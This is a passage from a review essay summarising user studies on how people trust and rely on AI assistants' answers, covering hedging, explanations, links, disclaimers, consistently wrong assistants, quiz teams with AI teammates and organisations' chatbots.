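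### What readers can tell from an answer

A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about which of its answers are wrong, but little of it reaches the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this loss with 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which participants never saw.

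On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
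| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In a second experiment, the explanations described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came in three lengths. Readers' estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate. This was a calculation from existing data, so the experiment didn't test how people would respond to an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence.

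These estimates are beliefs about accuracy, so they are closer to trust than to reliance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of their choices agreed with the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make these choices more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge that the questions required. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the census experiment, people who doubted the advice had no better alternative to it.

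All three models have since been superseded, so the figures for their own confidence may be out of date, but the problem persisted in 2026. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, from a 2024 study. It also gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its right answers.

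### "I'm not sure, but"

Small differences in an answer's wording can change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many introductory phrases and reports that people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm quite sure it's".

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to hedged answers when they can also look things up. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search assistant. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group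 and impersonal for the other.

| | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly | Wanted to use it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The first-person hedge had a significant effect in every column, and the impersonal one in none. (The 58.4% is how often people without the assistant happened to reach the same answer.)

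The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. When the assistant was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, but when the assistant was right, their accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.2%. People with no assistant, nearly all of whom searched the web, correctly answered 64.7% of the questions that the assistant got wrong. They normally searched to find an answer, whereas people with the assistant had to decide that its answer was worth checking.

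The effect of hedging on trust in this experiment also depended on how trust was defined. The first-person hedge made people less willing to use the assistant but did not change their beliefs about its competence and honesty (3.86 with the hedge, 3.90 without hedges). Self-reports were also not a reliable substitute for measuring behaviour. Participants said they had based their answers on reading the linked sources for about 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some had apparently read only the titles.

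### Reasons, links and contradictions

For their 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues invented an assistant called Theta and gave it answers and explanations written by GPT-4o in mid-2024. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions, with Theta right on half of them. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real web pages, some with both and some with neither. This is how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

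| | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002).

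People's ratings of the explanations did not reveal this problem. Adding an explanation raised the average rating of how well a response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale, from 2.58 to 5.52 when Theta was right and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. It also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Which format is best depends on how often the assistant is right. In the experiment, where it was right half the time, links alone gave the most accurate decisions overall. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they would decide correctly 69% of the time with links alone (0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8) and 74% of the time with links and an explanation. The two formats would be equally accurate with an assistant that is right about 57% of the time. At 90%, either group would do better to copy every answer, so for a good assistant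 the larger problem in these data is under-reliance.

The links fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps people decide well only if they can use it to verify the answer. But most people (189 of 308) never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still got only 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. This difference may overstate the links' benefit, because more careful people may be more likely to open them.

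Some explanations contradicted themselves. Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent (p = 0.002). Readers can catch this kind of error by dividing one number by another, so the result supports the verification argument well. However, it comes from only three explanations, and the contradictions occurred naturally in GPT-4o's text instead of being planted, so those questions may differ from the others in other ways. A newer model that contradicts itself less often would give readers fewer chances to notice its mistakes.

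### Three interventions on the same advice

Designers have proposed many ways of making people more careful with chatbots, but have seldom compared them. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three of these methods in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a study with 400 participants. Each participant answered two hard questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers supplied right and wrong advice on the law school questions equally often.

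One group saw the advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw it with coloured highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. A control group saw the advice alone.

For the law school questions, the first two columns of figures below are versions of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The last column divides the share of right advice people accepted by the share of wrong advice they accepted, so 1 means they could not tell the two apart.

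| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and the implied answer significantly reduced over-reliance, but people also seemed to reject more correct advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues found no improvement in the ratio for the jars under any of three definitions of reliance. One significant result in twelve comparisons could easily be chance, and the law school result depends on only two questions. A disclaimer on every answer also can't show people which answers are wrong.

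In the jar task, people who were given only the implied answer had to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, they rejected bad advice more often than the control group (43% against 15%) but accepted good advice less often (67% against 91%). Some may have decided that the advice wasn't worth the effort of doing the sum, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort would predict.

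On the law school questions, people's confidence rose more after they had relied on the advice too much or too little than after they had relied on it appropriately (p = 0.02). People who often used chatbots rated the advice as more accurate and helpful, but they did not rely on it more. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but the researchers set the quality of the advice themselves, so the results reflect how people handle advice more than how good GPT-4o was.

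### Assistants that are wrong every time

The participants in these experiments had little chance to learn how good the assistant was. Regular users have longer, so they might notice if an assistant kept giving bad advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

The third, with 420 students, is the clearest. They answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and then received advice on five of them. For the first four, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. For the fifth, the researchers picked a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students learned the right answer after each question.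 Some students talked with the assistant, which ran on GPT-4.5, and others saw only a one-line hint. These are the shares who ended up with the wrong answer to the fifth question:

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

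Students relied much less on an assistant that had misled them if they were given feedback. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference (p = 0.351 for the conversations). Feedback also had a drawback, because students who had seen the assistant proved right four times were the easiest to talk out of a correct answer. They had adjusted to its record, from which they could not know that its fifth answer was wrong.

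Stated trust did not match reliance in the second experiment, in which students received no feedback and the last question was one they felt unsure about. Afterwards, they estimated that the assistant that was always wrong had made more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they had followed the two about equally often on the last question (89% and 90%). They seem to have had some sense that one assistant was worse, but did not act on it.

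The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Across all the conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisors did so 65% of the time. People followed the AI's advice in most of their first disagreements with it, before it had any track record. Reliance started high and fell when people saw mistakes, rather than growing as the assistant built a record of good advice.

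OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, and the exact rates may differ for other models. A larger limitation is that Jones and colleagues instructed the assistants to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make things up, while asking participants not to look up the answers. An ordinary assistant's unintended mistakes might be less convincing, and its users could check the answers. But for many questions people ask chatbots, they never get the prompt, clear feedback that the students needed.

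### Quiz teams with AI players

Quiz competitions do provide such feedback, and the players want to win. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. Entrants had built these teammates with models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded.

In one part of the game, any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong interruption cost the team points. A team could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering. A team that left it unmuted was delegating, because it handed over the decision before seeing the answer. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs on, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal.

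In the other part, each team agreed on an answer, saw its two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%, and always picking the better one would have given 77.6%. This is a strong case of complementary performance, because no team could know in advance which AI was better on a given question.

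Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with a 12% increase in how often teams abandoned a wrong answer. The study did not assign explanations at random, so the increase may reflect better AIs citing more clues. In an analysis of 57 features, coherent reasoning predicted that an AI was right, but players were drawn to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Only grounding in evidence ranked among the six best predictors of both correctness and appeal to players.

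However, players seldom cited the AIs' explanations as their reason for a decision. In recordings of the games, they cited agreement between the AIs for 54.8% of revised answers, their own knowledge for 35.0%, explanations for 4.4% and confidence scores for 2.2%. Decisions that followed the confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Agreement was a much better guide but could mislead. When one AI shared the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

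These results all concern reliance, because Gor and colleagues recorded what teams did and said during play and did not measure trust with a questionnaire. The closest evidence of trust is the teams' choice of AI teammates. In the in-person tournament, these choices correlated fairly well with the AIs' scoring (0.76), although players started with no information about the AIs. Players also got better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time in early rounds and 75.0% in later ones.

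### Advice from an organization's chatbot

Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund is trying to complete a task rather than test the chatbot, and may assume that the airline takes responsibility for the answer. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on such cases. They distinguish reliance on an answer from scepticism (realizing that it may need checking) and verification (checking it). A customer can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the mistake.

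Few researchers have studied the first two steps, scepticism and verification. Of the 18 studies in the review's main table, two examined scepticism and six examined verification, while all 18 examined reliance. Direct studies of organizations' own chatbots are rare, so nobody yet knows whether seeing a company's name makes customers less careful. In the review's best-known example, the legal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. A customer could have checked that information, because the correct version was elsewhere on the airline's website.

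A general warning is the easiest remedy for an organization to adopt, but the evidence for it is some of the weakest. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. This result is another reason to doubt that the disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment would work elsewhere. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In a study by Ángel Cabrera and others, such descriptions improved appropriate reliance in three kinds of task.

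The three steps also show the limits of the verification argument. It explains why a contradiction or a good source can help when a longer explanation doesn't, but it concerns what people could check, and most of Theta's users never opened a link. Something has to make people doubt an answer before they check it. In the medical experiment, a first-person hedge did this for some people, although it gave them no way to check the answer. The quiz teams improved mostly by noticing when two AIs agreed, which is evidence that an answer is right but not a way of checking it. In the quiz study, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people and AI did better together without verification in Fok and Weld's sense.

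Checking also becomes less worthwhile as assistants improve, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account implies. The medical search assistant, the law school advice and Theta were all wrong half the time, so participants had far more reason to check than users of a more accurate assistant would.
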